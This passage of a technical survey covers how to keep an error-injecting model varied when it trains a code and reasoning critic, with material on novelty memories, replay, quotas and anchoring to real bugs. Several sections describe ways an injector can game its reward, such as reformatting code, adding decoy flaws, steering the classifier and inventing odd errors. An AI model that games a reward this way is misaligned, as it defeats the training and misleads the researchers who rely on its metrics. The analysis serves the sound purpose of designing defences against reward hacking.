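Once similarity affects the reward, an injector can increase its reward by changing whatever the measure detects. Word overlap is the easiest measure to game. R-Zero splits questions at spaces and keeps capital letters and punctuation, so even writing "n+1" as "n + 1" changes the words that BLEU compares. An injector could rename a loop variable, add a comment or rewrite a line in an equivalent form while still inserting the same off-by-one error. The validity check would accept these changes because the program is still wrong.

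Standardizing the code before comparing it would remove some of these tricks. A program can delete comments, replace variable names with placeholders and format every line the same way. But the injector could still put its off-by-one errors in different kinds of statement, such as loops, slices and array lookups. A critic needs the same check to find all of these errors, even though the statements have little text in common.

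If the reward compares embeddings, an injector could score well by placing the same flaw in code about different subjects. An off-by-one error in a payroll calculation and one in an image filter may have distant embeddings because the surrounding code differs. Comparing only edits of the same function makes this harder, but the injector could still vary comments or edit different parts of the function.

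A family label blocks these strategies if the classifier is accurate, but the injector may learn to influence the classifier. SPC's injector outputs an error type before each edit. If the reward were based on that output, the injector could label an edit as a misunderstood condition and then change a number. A separate classifier that is given only the original and altered code is safer, especially if a program first removes any comments the injector added.

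Even with an accurate classifier, an injector can earn a reward for variety by adding a decoy. It could combine its usual off-by-one error with a flipped sign in a place where the sign makes no difference. If the classifier assigns one label per edit and chooses the rarer family, the injector gets the reward even though only the off-by-one error breaks the code. The injector's validity check could restore altered lines one at a time, as SSR's does with files, and ignore those whose restoration doesn't change the test results.

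Labels that are too narrow let the injector game the reward in another way. If errors at the start and end of a loop count as separate families, an injector can alternate between them and earn the full reward for variety, even though one check of the loop's bounds would expose both. A residual category can be too broad, grouping unrelated errors and penalizing the injector for trying new ones.

A judge that compares pairs, like R-Quest's, doesn't need a list of families, but its instructions must define what counts as the same flaw. R-Quest tells its judge to ignore changes in wording and numbers. For an injector, the judge would have to determine whether the same check would expose both errors.

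Because any of these measures may fail, researchers also need a measure that does not affect the reward. Li and colleagues used the frozen base model to compute R-Quest's reward and GPT-5.6-Sol to measure the results. For an injector, people could label the flaw families in a few hundred edits from several points in training. If the reward's measure shows steady variety while the labels show fewer families over time, the injector is probably exploiting the measure.

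## Memory of past flaws and rewards for novelty

A penalty for repetition within a batch doesn't prevent repetition across batches. Suppose an injector writes eight edits of every function, each from a different flaw family. It could use the same eight families for the whole run without losing any reward, and an edit from a ninth family would earn no more than the others. An injector could also switch to a second set of families for a week and then return to the first. To discourage either habit, the reward has to depend on how each edit compares with a record of earlier ones.

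### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

Novelty rewards come from evolutionary computation, where a program repeatedly alters candidate solutions and keeps those with the highest scores. Selecting by score can stall the search. For example, a robot scored on how close it finishes to a maze's goal may settle in a dead end right beside it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) replaced the score with a reward for behaving differently from earlier candidates, a method called novelty search.

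The program keeps an archive of candidates whose behavior was unusual when they first appeared. The novelty of a new candidate *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbors in the archive and the current population:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the *i*-th nearest neighbor. If the novelty exceeds a threshold, the candidate joins the archive.

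The distance is between behaviors, not between the designs that produce them. For a walking robot, the behavior could be the place where it ends up, so all controllers that lead to the same place count as the same behavior. Lehman and Stanley argue that this makes the search manageable, because endlessly many controllers produce only a limited number of behaviors. In their experiments, novelty search solved the maze in fewer attempts than a search guided by distance to the goal, and its walking robots got farther.

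An injector also needs a measure that treats many different edits as the same flaw. But unlike novelty search, it can't ignore quality, because an invalid or obvious error is of little use to the critic even if it is new.

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduces MAP-Elites, an algorithm that searches for candidates that are both varied and good. The user chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their ranges into a grid of cells. Each cell holds only the best candidate found so far with those features. The program picks a stored candidate at random, makes an altered copy, and measures the copy's features and performance. The copy takes the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a worse performer, so a fast, tall robot never displaces a slow, short one.

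For an injector, the cells could be combinations of flaw family and type of code, and performance could be how often the critic misses the error. An off-by-one error that the critic misses 60% of the time would replace one it misses 40% of the time, but would not replace a missing precondition that it misses 10% of the time.

Some cells may stay empty, either because no candidate can have those features or because the search failed to find one. Empty cells would be useful to an injector's developers. For example, Juneja and colleagues only suspect that their injector struggled to write errors about theorem preconditions, and an empty cell would have revealed such a gap during training.

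The main drawback of MAP-Elites is the amount of computation it requires. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) point out in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that it needs many performance measurements. For an injector, each measurement means running a validity check and a critic. The scores also go out of date as the critic learns.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, give some evidence that the grid helps when a language model makes the alterations. They used GPT-4.1 mini to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. The grid sorted programs by the number of processes they started and the amount of memory they covered. When a single cell replaced the grid, the search found weaker programs, especially in later rounds.

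### R-Diverse's memory of past questions

R-Diverse, by Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind R-Quest), is the most detailed test of a memory with language models, though it trained question proposers rather than error injectors. It started from R-Zero. As R-Zero's batch penalty fell, new questions became more similar both to those from earlier rounds and to others in the same round. The penalty missed the first kind of repetition because it does not cover earlier rounds, and the second because it compares wording instead of solutions.

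R-Diverse's memory stores an embedding of every earlier question of suitable difficulty, meaning that between 30% and 80% of the solver's answers agreed. A new question *q* with embedding $\phi(q)$ then loses reward according to its similarity to the memory *M*:

$$P(q) = \gamma\Big[\max_{e \in M} \cos(\phi(q), e) - \tau_{\max}\Big]_+ + (1-\gamma)\Big[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{e \in M} \cos(\phi(q), e) - \tau_{\text{mean}}\Big]_+$$

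The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. Li and colleagues set *γ* to 0.5, $\tau_{\max}$ to 0.5 and $\tau_{\text{mean}}$ to 0.25. The maximum term penalizes a close copy of any past question. The mean term penalizes questions in an area that the proposer has already covered heavily, even if no past question is a close match. In novelty search, the maximum term would correspond to setting *k* to 1, and the mean term to setting *k* to the size of the whole archive.

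For example, a question with a similarity of 0.9 to its closest match and 0.35 to the memory on average loses 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. This is a large penalty, because the paper's reward for difficulty is at most 0.5. However, the memory doesn't rule out repetition. An exact copy of an old question also loses only 0.25 if its average similarity to the memory is below the threshold. If the copy's difficulty is ideal, its reward before the batch penalty is still 0.25, compared with 0.2 for a completely new question on which 80% of the solver's answers agree.

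To compare solutions instead of wording, a coding model first turns each question into a short Python function that solves it. The prompt forbids comments and meaningful variable names, and requires the question's numbers to be the function's default arguments. A second model then embeds the function. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits becomes almost the same program as one about vehicles and their wheels. Li and colleagues also found three generated questions that ask, in different words, how many arrangements of the letters in "MATHEMATICS" have no adjacent vowels.

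The memory also supplies 30% of the solver's training questions in each round. These questions come from earlier rounds so that the solver keeps practicing what it has learned.

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 42.58 on seven mathematics benchmarks. After three rounds, R-Zero reached 49.07 and R-Diverse 50.68. R-Diverse then rose to 52.59 after five rounds, while R-Zero fell to 42.9, almost its starting score. R-Diverse led by only 1.6 points after three rounds, and its larger benefit was that it kept improving with more training.

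The gain from the last two rounds is less certain than it appears from the average. More than half of it comes from the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, which have few problems and on which scores varied widely. The 2025 score was 2.19 after the second round, 16.04 after the fourth and 11.04 after the fifth. With an 8-billion-parameter model, R-Diverse rose from 55.40 after three rounds to 56.46 after five, while R-Zero fell from 54.69 to 53.1.

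Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system, using the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Part removed | Mathematics average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.59 | |
| Whole memory | 49.62 | −2.97 |
| Both penalty terms | 49.88 | −2.71 |
| Maximum term | 50.60 | −1.99 |
| Mean term | 50.64 | −1.95 |
| Old questions in the solver's training | 51.18 | −1.41 |
| Whole comparison by solution | 50.50 | −2.09 |
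| Translation into a program | 50.79 | −1.80 |
| Comparison by embedding | 51.05 | −1.54 |

The memory penalty contributed most. Including old questions in the solver's training helped mainly when the penalty was active. Removing them then lowered performance by 1.41 points, whereas removing the whole memory lowered it by only 0.26 points more than removing the penalty alone. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation that the solver forgets more when the penalty keeps pushing the proposer toward new questions.

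To check the effect on repetition, GPT-4o compared each new question with its three nearest neighbors in the memory. The share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84% with R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% with R-Diverse. Both shares are high partly because GPT-4o was told to count any two questions with the same core method as duplicates and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. The memory also grows every round, which makes a close match more likely by chance and could explain part of R-Zero's rise, though not R-Diverse's fall.

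The extra variety didn't make the questions too easy or too hard. The solver from the previous round answered between 47% and 50.5% of each new set correctly, close to the 50% that earns the highest reward.

Other question proposers also seem to benefit from a memory. *SPELL* (2025), which trains models to work with long documents, gives its proposer access to recent history. It reports that removing this access lowered the average score by 2.9 points and made the questions' difficulty erratic. *OpenSIR* (2025) gives its proposer examples from a growing pool of earlier problems to use when writing new ones, and its novelty score combines suitable difficulty with variety of concepts.

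### Adapting the memory to injected errors

No published study appears to have tested a novelty memory on an error injector, so the design below is a proposal. The nearest system is SSR, in which Wei and colleagues turned failed repairs into new bugs so that long training runs would keep producing distinct bugs. But SSR's reward doesn't compare a new bug with earlier ones.

The first decision is how to represent an error. R-Diverse represents each question by the program that solves it, because its solver should practice a variety of solutions. A critic should practice a variety of checks, so it is natural to represent each error by the check that would expose it.

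Software engineers do something similar in mutation testing, where they insert small faults, called mutants, into a program to see whether its tests catch them. *Effectively Sampling Higher Order Mutants Using Causal Effect* (2021) represents each mutant by its kill vector, a list with a 1 for each test that catches the mutant and a 0 for each test that doesn't. It measures variety as the number of distinct vectors divided by the number of mutants. *Empirical Evaluation of Mutation-based Test Prioritization Techniques* (2017) applies a related idea to the tests, requiring a good set to distinguish every mutant from the original program and from every other mutant.

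Kill vectors don't need an encoder, and an injector can't change them by renaming a variable. However, they can only be compared within one program, because the same off-by-one mistake has unrelated vectors in two programs with different tests. They are therefore better suited to comparing edits of one function in a GRPO group than to a memory that covers thousands of programs. Even within one function, an off-by-one error and a flipped sign can have identical vectors if the function has only one test.

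For the memory, a frozen language model could read the original and altered steps and describe the check needed to catch the error in a standard form, without names or numbers. For example, APRM's critic missed a misuse of the alternating series test and a misuse of Jensen's inequality. The two solutions share almost no wording, but listing the theorem's conditions and testing each one would catch both errors, so the memory would count them as the same flaw.

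This may be too coarse for some critics. If a critic learns to check the conditions of series theorems but still overlooks those of Jensen's inequality, it needs separate practice on the two errors. Researchers could test for this by training a critic on one error and measuring its recall on the other.

The memory should store only errors that pass the validity check, and it should merge errors that behave identically. Both steps are important when language models write the errors. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared faults written by language models with faults from traditional tools, using 851 real Java bugs as a reference. The models' faults were more varied and behaved more like real bugs, but the share of duplicates was 9.38 percentage points higher and the share of edits that left the program's behavior unchanged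 was 3.64 points higher.

The reward for distance should then apply only to errors that are both valid and hard. With APRM's values, an invalid edit would still earn −1 and a caught error 0, while a missed error would earn

$$r = 1 + \lambda \rho$$

where *ρ* is the error's novelty on a scale from 0 to 1 and *λ* sets the size of the bonus. If *λ* is 0.5, an off-by-one error with a novelty of 0.1 earns 1.05, and a missing precondition with a novelty of 0.9 earns 1.45. Without the two conditions, an injector could collect the bonus for nonsense or for unusual errors that any critic would notice.

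The bonus may have to be large. Suppose that all edits are valid and that off-by-one errors fool the critic 30% of the time, but missing preconditions only 15%. Their average rewards are 0.30 × (1 + 0.1*λ*) and 0.15 × (1 + 0.9*λ*), which are equal when *λ* is about 1.4. With a smaller bonus, off-by-one errors would still earn more on average, even though they are far less novel.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can also magnify trivial differences in novelty. Suppose all eight edits in a group fool the critic, seven with a novelty of 0.10 and the eighth with 0.11. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.6, the same as if it had been the only edit to fool the critic. Random variation in the embeddings would then steer the training. Rounding novelty to a few levels would remove most of this noise, as would subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation.

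### Replaying errors from past injectors

Even a varied injector will neglect some families of flaws at any given time, and the critic may forget how to catch them. The memory of past flaws can keep these families in the critic's training data even when the injector no longer writes them. APRM already replays errors from past injectors, but Juneja and colleagues' ablations cover only the entropy bonus and the optimizer, so they don't show how much replay contributes.

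There is little evidence on how much replay a critic needs. R-Diverse's 30% is a single setting, and it applies to a solver. Kumar and colleagues tested different amounts of history in Core War, where each round evolves a program to beat the winners of earlier rounds. Using the last ten winners instead of only the latest one produced 77% fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. However, the programs became better at beating or tying unfamiliar human-written programs with every history length tested, including a single past winner.

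Studies of other games disagree about the best mix of current and past opponents. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), a simulated badminton player tended to stop improving after about 3 million training steps against mostly recent versions of itself, so later training drew most of its opponents from a broader range of past versions. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that, in a card game, training against the current player did better than training against saved ones in all six comparisons, in one case by 90.1% to 88.7%. The paper suggests that old opponents add variety but give a less targeted learning signal. Forgetting probably matters more for a critic than for a card player, because users will give the critic errors of every kind, including ones that its latest injector never writes.

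A simple rule, used in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), is to choose the latest opponent with probability *p* and divide the remaining probability equally among earlier ones. With *p* at 0.7 and ten earlier injectors, each earlier injector would supply 3% of the errors. The weakness of equal shares, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains, is that much of the training goes to opponents that are now too weak to teach anything. A more selective method, prioritized fictitious self-play, chooses a past opponent *B* for player *A* with probability

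$$\frac{f(P[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(P[A \text{ beats } C])}$$

where the sum covers all the stored opponents. If *f* decreases as *A*'s chance of winning increases, the hardest opponents appear most often.

For a critic, flaw families could take the place of opponents. Each family's weight would be the share of its errors that the critic currently misses. If the critic misses 10% of off-by-one errors, 20% of flipped signs and 70% of missing preconditions, these families would make up the same percentages of the replayed errors. A family's share would rise automatically when the critic starts to forget it. A cap on each share would stop a family the critic can't learn from crowding out the others.

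Choosing stored errors at random would work much worse, because the sample would reproduce any earlier collapse. Suppose missing preconditions make up 1% of the memory, and the critic trains on 2,000 errors per round, 600 of them replayed. A random sample would include about six missing preconditions, while sampling equally from ten error families would include 60.

A critic that sees the same stored errors too often could memorize the particular altered lines. *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains a question proposer and a solver, tested several ways to fill incomplete training batches. Reusing old questions without limit led the solver to overfit them, and periodically clearing the stored questions worked best. Keeping past injectors as well as their errors would prevent some of this memorization, because an old injector can insert its usual kinds of error into new code.

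### How a novelty memory can fail

An injector can earn a large novelty bonus with errors that are strange but of little use for training the critic. For example, it could make a function fail only when a list has exactly 17 items, then use 18, then 19. Each error is valid and hard to spot, but almost nobody writes such code by mistake. Removing numbers from the description of the check would make all of these errors count as one family. The injector could still invent other oddities, and language allows a great many of them. Mouret and Clune note that novelty search works poorly when the space of possible behaviors is very large.

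Bug generators can drift toward unrealistic bugs even without a novelty bonus. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) reports that a fixer trained against a bug generator improved at first and later got worse, especially on human-written bugs. The paper attributes the decline to the generator drifting toward peculiar edits that fail the tests and still earn reward. A bonus for distance from past errors would probably strengthen that drift, because it would reward unrealistic errors as much as neglected real ones.

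A permanent archive can also stop working once it covers every kind of flaw the injector can write. Suppose there are twenty such families and the archive contains close examples of them all. Every new error is then close to an archived one, so each family earns almost the same small bonus, and the injector can collapse onto whichever family fools the critic most often. Training the critic requires the injector to keep using every family, but novelty search rewards it only for discovering them.

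R-Diverse's mean term avoids part of this problem because the memory keeps every suitable question, so it reflects how often each kind has appeared. But the term would still penalize a family of errors that the critic has become worse at catching. For example, if off-by-one errors made up most of the early training, their reward would stay low even after the critic's recall on them fell from 95% to 50% and they were worth practicing again. Measuring novelty against only the last few thousand errors would help. Researchers could also retest the current critic on a sample of stored errors and remove the penalty from any family it has begun to miss. With twenty families and 50 errors from each, a retest would take only 1,000 verdicts.

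The memory and the novelty bonus also depend on the encoder. If the model that describes the checks gives many unfamiliar errors the same vague description, such as "test the function on a typical input", new families will register as repeats. If it describes one flaw in several ways, the injector can earn a novelty bonus for repeating it. Similarity thresholds don't carry over between encoders, because some give even unrelated code a high similarity.

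A larger memory also produces more false matches. If each unrelated stored error has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the similarity threshold, a new error has about a 10% chance of a false match in a memory of 100 errors. In a memory of 10,000, a false match is almost certain, so a penalty based on the closest match would apply to nearly every new error.

An encoder's embeddings can also fail to show a loss of variety. Kumar and colleagues compared Core War programs from 96 separate runs by embedding their source code and by recording how they performed against human-written opponents. Over the rounds, the programs' performance became more alike across runs, but the embeddings stayed as varied as before.

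R-Diverse's evaluation is partly exposed to this problem, because its similarity measures use the same embeddings as its reward. GPT-4o's judgments are more independent, but GPT-4o compared each new question with three old ones that were selected using those embeddings. A repeated question that the encoder failed to match could therefore escape both the penalty and the evaluation. For an injector, people could label a few hundred pairs of errors, including pairs that the encoder places far apart, by whether the same check would expose both errors. The labels would show how often the encoder misses a repeated flaw, and researchers could use them to set the similarity threshold before training.

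## Error menus, filters and anchoring to real errors

A novelty bonus lets the injector write any error and adjusts the reward afterward. Researchers can instead limit the injector's choices in advance, by giving it a list of permitted edits or assigning a flaw family to each edit. They can also reward the injector for staying close to real errors, or discard part of its output before the critic trains on it.

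### Fixed menus

The strictest limit on an injector is a closed list of edits. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) uses one in BugLab, a system for finding small bugs in Python code. A program lists every permitted rewrite of a function, about 130 on average, and the injector, called the selector, picks one. A rewrite can substitute the wrong variable, swap two arguments of a call, change an operator to a compatible one, or change a common literal, such as 0 to 1 or True to False. The critic, called the detector, must find the altered location and choose the rewrite that repairs it, or report that the function has no bug.

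The two models train in turn. The selector proposes five rewrites of each function, the detector trains on them, and the selector then learns to predict which of the five gave the detector the highest loss. A detector from a separate run correctly repaired 64.2% of the bugs the selector produced after half a day of training and 60.5% of those it produced after six and a half days, so the bugs became somewhat harder to repair.

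A closed list also makes errors easy to count, and Allamanis and colleagues published one of the few counts for a trained injector.

| Kind of bug | Real bugs | Random rewrites | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | 53.8% | 58.6% | 42.5% |
| Wrong comparison operator | 17.1% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Swapped arguments | 11.9% | 8.4% | 23.8% |
| Wrong Boolean operator | 8.1% | 2.2% | 6.4% |
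| Wrong literal | 3.7% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| Wrong binary operator | 3.4% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Wrong assignment operator | 1.9% | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Effective number of kinds | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.8 |

The last row is calculated from the shares. The selector's bugs were more evenly spread across kinds than the random rewrites, but they matched the real bugs less closely. About 24% of them would have to change kind to match the real bugs, compared with 19% of the random ones.

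Training against a critic therefore doesn't always narrow an injector. BugLab's design may have helped, because the selector learned the hardest of five rewrites for each function separately, and the hardest kind can differ between functions. But the count covers only one late snapshot, so it would miss any rotation during training. It also wouldn't reveal narrowing within a kind, such as always swapping the first two arguments.

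Training with the selector instead of random rewrites helped the detector locate and repair more of 2,374 real bugs. The share rose from 21.2% to 24.2% with one network design and from 20.6% to 24.0% with another. But Allamanis and colleagues collected only real bugs that their rewrites could produce, so this test can't measure how well the detector handles bugs outside the menu. The menu doesn't include forgotten cases or unchecked preconditions, so the detector never trains on them.

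A menu doesn't guarantee that each edit is an error. In Python, `x.find(y)` returns −1 when the text is missing and never anything lower, so changing `== -1` to `<= -1` has no effect. BugLab doesn't run tests, so it would count this change as a bug. The detector's loss on such an edit is likely to be high because there is nothing wrong to find, and this rewards the selector for choosing it. Allamanis and colleagues also suspect that the selector learned to alter default settings, such as a number of retries, where a different value is harmless. They checked 1,000 of the detector's warnings on popular Python packages and found 19 real bugs. Most of the false warnings concerned literals.

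A looser menu, such as SPC's list of five error types, lists only the types and lets a language model write the edit. SPC's injector still chooses the type, so it can end up using only one of the five.

### Quotas by flaw family

A quota takes that choice away. A program draws a flaw family at random and names it in the prompt, the injector writes several edits of that family for one function, and GRPO compares those edits only with one another. If $q_i$ is the fixed probability of drawing family *i*, the expected reward is

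$$J = \sum_i q_i r_i$$

This is the earlier bandit objective, except that training can no longer change each error family's share, so the injector can increase its reward only by writing better errors within each family.

The effect is visible in a single update. Suppose a group contains four off-by-one edits, three of which fool the critic, and four missing preconditions, one of which fools it. Half of the edits succeed, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages sum to +2 for the off-by-one edits and −2 for the missing preconditions, so the update moves probability toward off-by-one edits.

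With separate comparisons, each successful off-by-one edit gets +0.58 and the failed one −1.73. The successful missing precondition gets +1.73 and the three failed ones −0.58 each. Both families now total zero. They always will, because the advantages in a group sum to zero, so neither family can grow at the other's expense. The rare success in the harder family also gets the largest increase. (Shared weights can still carry habits from one family to another.)

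Dividing eight edits among four families would leave only two per family, and an edit compared only with itself always has an advantage of zero. Giving each group a single family is therefore better, even though covering several families for one function then takes several groups.

The program also has to check that the injector wrote the type of error requested. Suppose the critic misses 60% of off-by-one edits and 10% of missing preconditions. An injector asked for a missing precondition would then earn more reward by writing an off-by-one edit, and it could collapse to that one error whatever type was requested. A separate classifier can reject such edits, but it has to be accurate. If it accepts 90% of genuine missing preconditions, they earn the reward 9% of the time. Off-by-one edits earn it more often than that if the classifier wrongly accepts more than 15% of them as missing preconditions.

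The closest published example is *SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which has no critic and prompts its injector instead of training it. A language model rewrites good answers to contain a correctness error, a logic error or a hallucination, in equal proportions. A second stage trains the model to make the flawed answers less probable and the originals more probable.

Rao and colleagues had two larger models judge whether the rewritten answers contained the requested type of error. One judge found hallucinations in 47,069 of the rewritten answers, compared with 6,515 of the dataset's ordinary rejected answers. If the judges rated one answer for each of the dataset's roughly 64,000 prompts, between 61% and 74% of the rewrites contained the requested error, depending on the type of error and the judge. Rao and colleagues don't describe removing the rewrites that lacked it.

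Mixing error types raised the average score only slightly. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 64.3 over seven scores before training and 68.5 after training on errors of no specified type. Training on a single type gave averages between 68.3 and 69.9, and training on all three types in equal shares gave 70.2. The highest average, 70.7, came from training on logic errors and hallucinations without correctness errors. Mixing helped more on grade-school math problems, where the model scored 71.8 with logic errors alone, 69.6 with correctness errors alone, and 79.8 with both together.

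A quota on requests does not determine the share of each error family that reaches the critic, because some families pass the validity check more often than others. At the validity rates given earlier, collecting 1,000 valid errors from each family would take about 1,050 requests for off-by-one edits and 2,000 for unjustified assumptions. Some requests are also impossible to fulfill, since a function with no loop or index has no bound to get wrong. The program should therefore draw only from families that suit the code.

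Quotas can also match each family's share of real errors instead of being equal. Matching the real shares in BugLab's table would give wrong assignment operators only 38 of every 2,000 errors, which may be too few to learn from, while equal shares would give them 286. A mixture of the two avoids both extremes. Some requests should also leave the family open, so that the injector can still write errors that the list doesn't include. Quotas don't prevent the injector from narrowing within a family. Preventing that requires one of the batch or memory penalties.

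### Anchoring to a reference set

An injector that follows its quotas can still write errors that nobody would make. One remedy is to anchor it to real errors. A KL penalty anchors the injector only to its starting model, whose invented bugs may already be unrealistic. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* uses a reference set of bugs instead.

One 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model both writes and repairs the bugs. As the injector, it receives a Python task with a correct solution and writes a version that runs but fails at least one test. It writes four bugs per task, and as the fixer it tries to repair each one four times. An invalid bug earns the injector −1. A valid bug earns 1 if between 25% and 75% of the repairs succeed, and −0.2 if all or none do. The paper also sets a reward of 0 for other repair rates, but four attempts cannot produce any.

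To test the fixer, the researchers built BugSourceBench, which keeps the tasks and tests the same and varies only where the bugs come from. It has four sources:

- **Human:** annotators made one to four small edits to a correct solution.
- **Human-edited:** annotators changed a failed solution by GPT-5 mini and kept it incorrect.
- **Qwen-7B:** the model tried to solve the task and failed.
- **gpt-oss-20b:** a stronger model tried to solve the task and failed.

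The "human" bugs are therefore deliberate insertions, written to look like developers' mistakes. The last two sources contain errors that the models made while trying to be correct, which are the errors a critic of model-written code most needs to catch.

Under plain self-play, the fixer improved and then declined as the injector drifted toward unrealistic bugs. The decline was steepest on the two sources that involved people. Meanwhile, the injector's bugs kept getting harder for a fixer that was held constant. The injector still drifted when the two roles had separate weights.

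Anchoring changes the training of both roles. For the injector, an embedding model converts each edit, meaning the difference between the correct program and the buggy one, into a list of numbers. The edit's similarity $s$ is its average cosine similarity to the five nearest edits in the reference set, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A valid bug then earns

$$r = r_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(s - B)$$

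where $r_{\text{base}}$ is the reward above, *B* is a running average of recent similarities, *λ* is 0.2, and the clip keeps the bonus within a fixed range.

GRPO can magnify this small bonus, just as it can magnify small differences in novelty. Valid bugs earn either 1 or −0.2 before the bonus, so all four bugs in a group will often have the same base reward. When they do, the update depends entirely on their similarity to the reference set.

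Training sometimes gives the fixer a reference bug for the same task instead of the generated one. The injector doesn't learn from these episodes because it didn't write the bug. When the researchers updated it on them anyway, the average repair rate fell from 36.1% to 33.6%.

The reference set contains 900 bugs from training tasks, divided equally among the four sources. The table gives the share of bugs in 127 other tasks that each fixer repaired in one attempt.

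| Training | Human | Human-edited | Qwen-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 58.3% | 30.8% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 25.8% |
| Fixer only, frozen injector | 58.3% | 30.7% | 10.2% | 12.6% | 27.9% |
| Self-play with syntax-tree mutations | 59.8% | 26.8% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 23.4% |
| Plain self-play | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 29.1% |
| Anchored, human references only | 67.5% | 37.8% | 11.8% | 11.0% | 32.0% |
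| Anchored, model references only | 65.4% | 41.7% | 13.4% | 17.3% | 34.4% |
| Anchored, all references | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 36.1% |

The paper swaps the averages for the human-only and model-only reference sets. Those two averages, and the one for syntax-tree mutations, are calculated here from the individual scores.

Anchoring raised the average by 7 percentage points over plain self-play. About three quarters of the gain came from the two kinds of model bug, and most of the rest from the human-edited bugs. The 1.3-point gain on human bugs amounts to fewer than two tasks. Plain self-play still beat the base model on human bugs, so its drift is visible in the training curves but not in this table. The researchers chose checkpoints by results on validation tasks, which would favor a checkpoint from before the decline.

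Adding reference bugs alone to plain self-play raised the average from 29.1% to 29.5%, and adding the similarity reward alone raised it to 30.9%, but adding both raised it to 36.1%. Exposure to the reference bugs doesn't explain this gain, because the fixer-only version trained on the same bugs and averaged 27.9%. The paper suggests that the reward keeps the injector realistic while the reference bugs protect the fixer when the injector changes. The combined result was similar with a different embedding model (36.4%) and with other numbers of nearest neighbors (34.7% to 35.8%).

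It is harder to interpret how the makeup of the reference set affects results. Human references gave the best result on human bugs, as expected. But using only references from models gave worse results on both kinds of model bug than using the full set, half of which came from people. The variety of the references may matter as well as how closely they match the test.

Limiting the injector to a menu can make the fixer worse, as the syntax-tree mutation version shows. In that version, the injector could only choose among predefined changes to the program's structure, much as in BugLab, and the fixer scored below the base model on average. It did worse on every source except the human bugs, whose small local edits are the closest to what a mutation can produce. On DebugBench, an outside set of buggy Python programs, it did slightly better than the base model (56.6% against 55.0%) but worse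 than plain self-play (58.7%).

The size of anchoring's benefit depends on which of two averages is used for plain self-play with shared weights. The paper reports 29.1% in its main results but 20.9% in its comparison of shared and separate weights, for what appears to be the same set-up. In the comparison, the score on human bugs is 31.7% instead of 63.7%, while the scores on the two kinds of model bug are slightly higher. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a checkpoint from after the drift set in would fit these numbers.

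The study measured realism and repair but didn't count how many flaw families the injector used. In its breakdown of the fixer's results by bug type, anchoring beat plain self-play on logic errors (21% against 16%), missing edge cases (12% against 9%) and misuse of libraries (29% against 18%), but not on wrong values or a category for other bugs. These figures can't show whether the injector practiced all of those types or only a few that taught general skills.

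Anchoring can even narrow an injector's output. The similarity reward scores each edit separately, so an injector can get the full bonus by repeating one typical error. The reward also favors error families that are common in the reference set. Suppose the set contains 60 nearly identical off-by-one edits and five missing preconditions that differ from one another. Another off-by-one edit might have an average similarity of 0.95 to its five nearest neighbors. An exact copy of one of the missing preconditions would score lower, even though it is a real error, because its similarity is 1 to the original and perhaps 0.6 to each of the other four, for an average of 0.68.

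Comparing each edit only with references from its assigned family would remove this advantage. Researchers could also measure similarity in the other direction by finding the closest generated edit for each reference bug. An injector that wrote only off-by-one edits would do well on the paper's measure but leave most of the other reference bugs without a close match.

### Accidental bugs and teacher-approved bugs

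Realistic errors can also come from a model's unintended mistakes. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) has a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 add a feature to an existing project, with instructions not to break anything. Whenever the new code makes an existing test fail, the system keeps the result as a bug. For comparison, the same agent inserts subtle bugs on purpose.

Sonwane and colleagues used a language model to sort bugs into ten categories. Among the synthetic bugs, the accidental ones were spread most evenly across the categories, and their mix was close to that of bugs from real repositories. Most of the deliberate bugs fell into just two categories, stale or corrupted state and unintended changes to shared objects. The prompt probably caused much of this concentration, since all five of its suggestions involve shared or altered state. The paper shows the shares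 only in a chart, without the numbers needed to calculate an effective number of categories.

The accidental bugs were similar in kind to real ones but much larger. The average change covered 4.2 files and 4,376 tokens, while fixes for the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified average 1.2 files and 394 tokens. A critic trained on such large changes might learn to search a long patch for problems but get little practice finding a single wrong line.

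Training on successful repairs of the accidental bugs raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 49.9% to 51.9%. The same number of repairs of deliberate bugs left it at 49.9%. A 14-billion-parameter model did not improve by imitating repairs of accidental bugs (its score went from 41.1% to 40.4%), but it reached 42.2% with reinforcement learning on those bugs.

A failing test is also weak evidence of an accidental error. In one published example, a project's tests fail if the contrast of a color scheme improves, and the developer sees a congratulatory message with instructions to update the stored values. The system recorded the improvement as a bug. A critic trained on many such cases would learn to flag good changes as errors.

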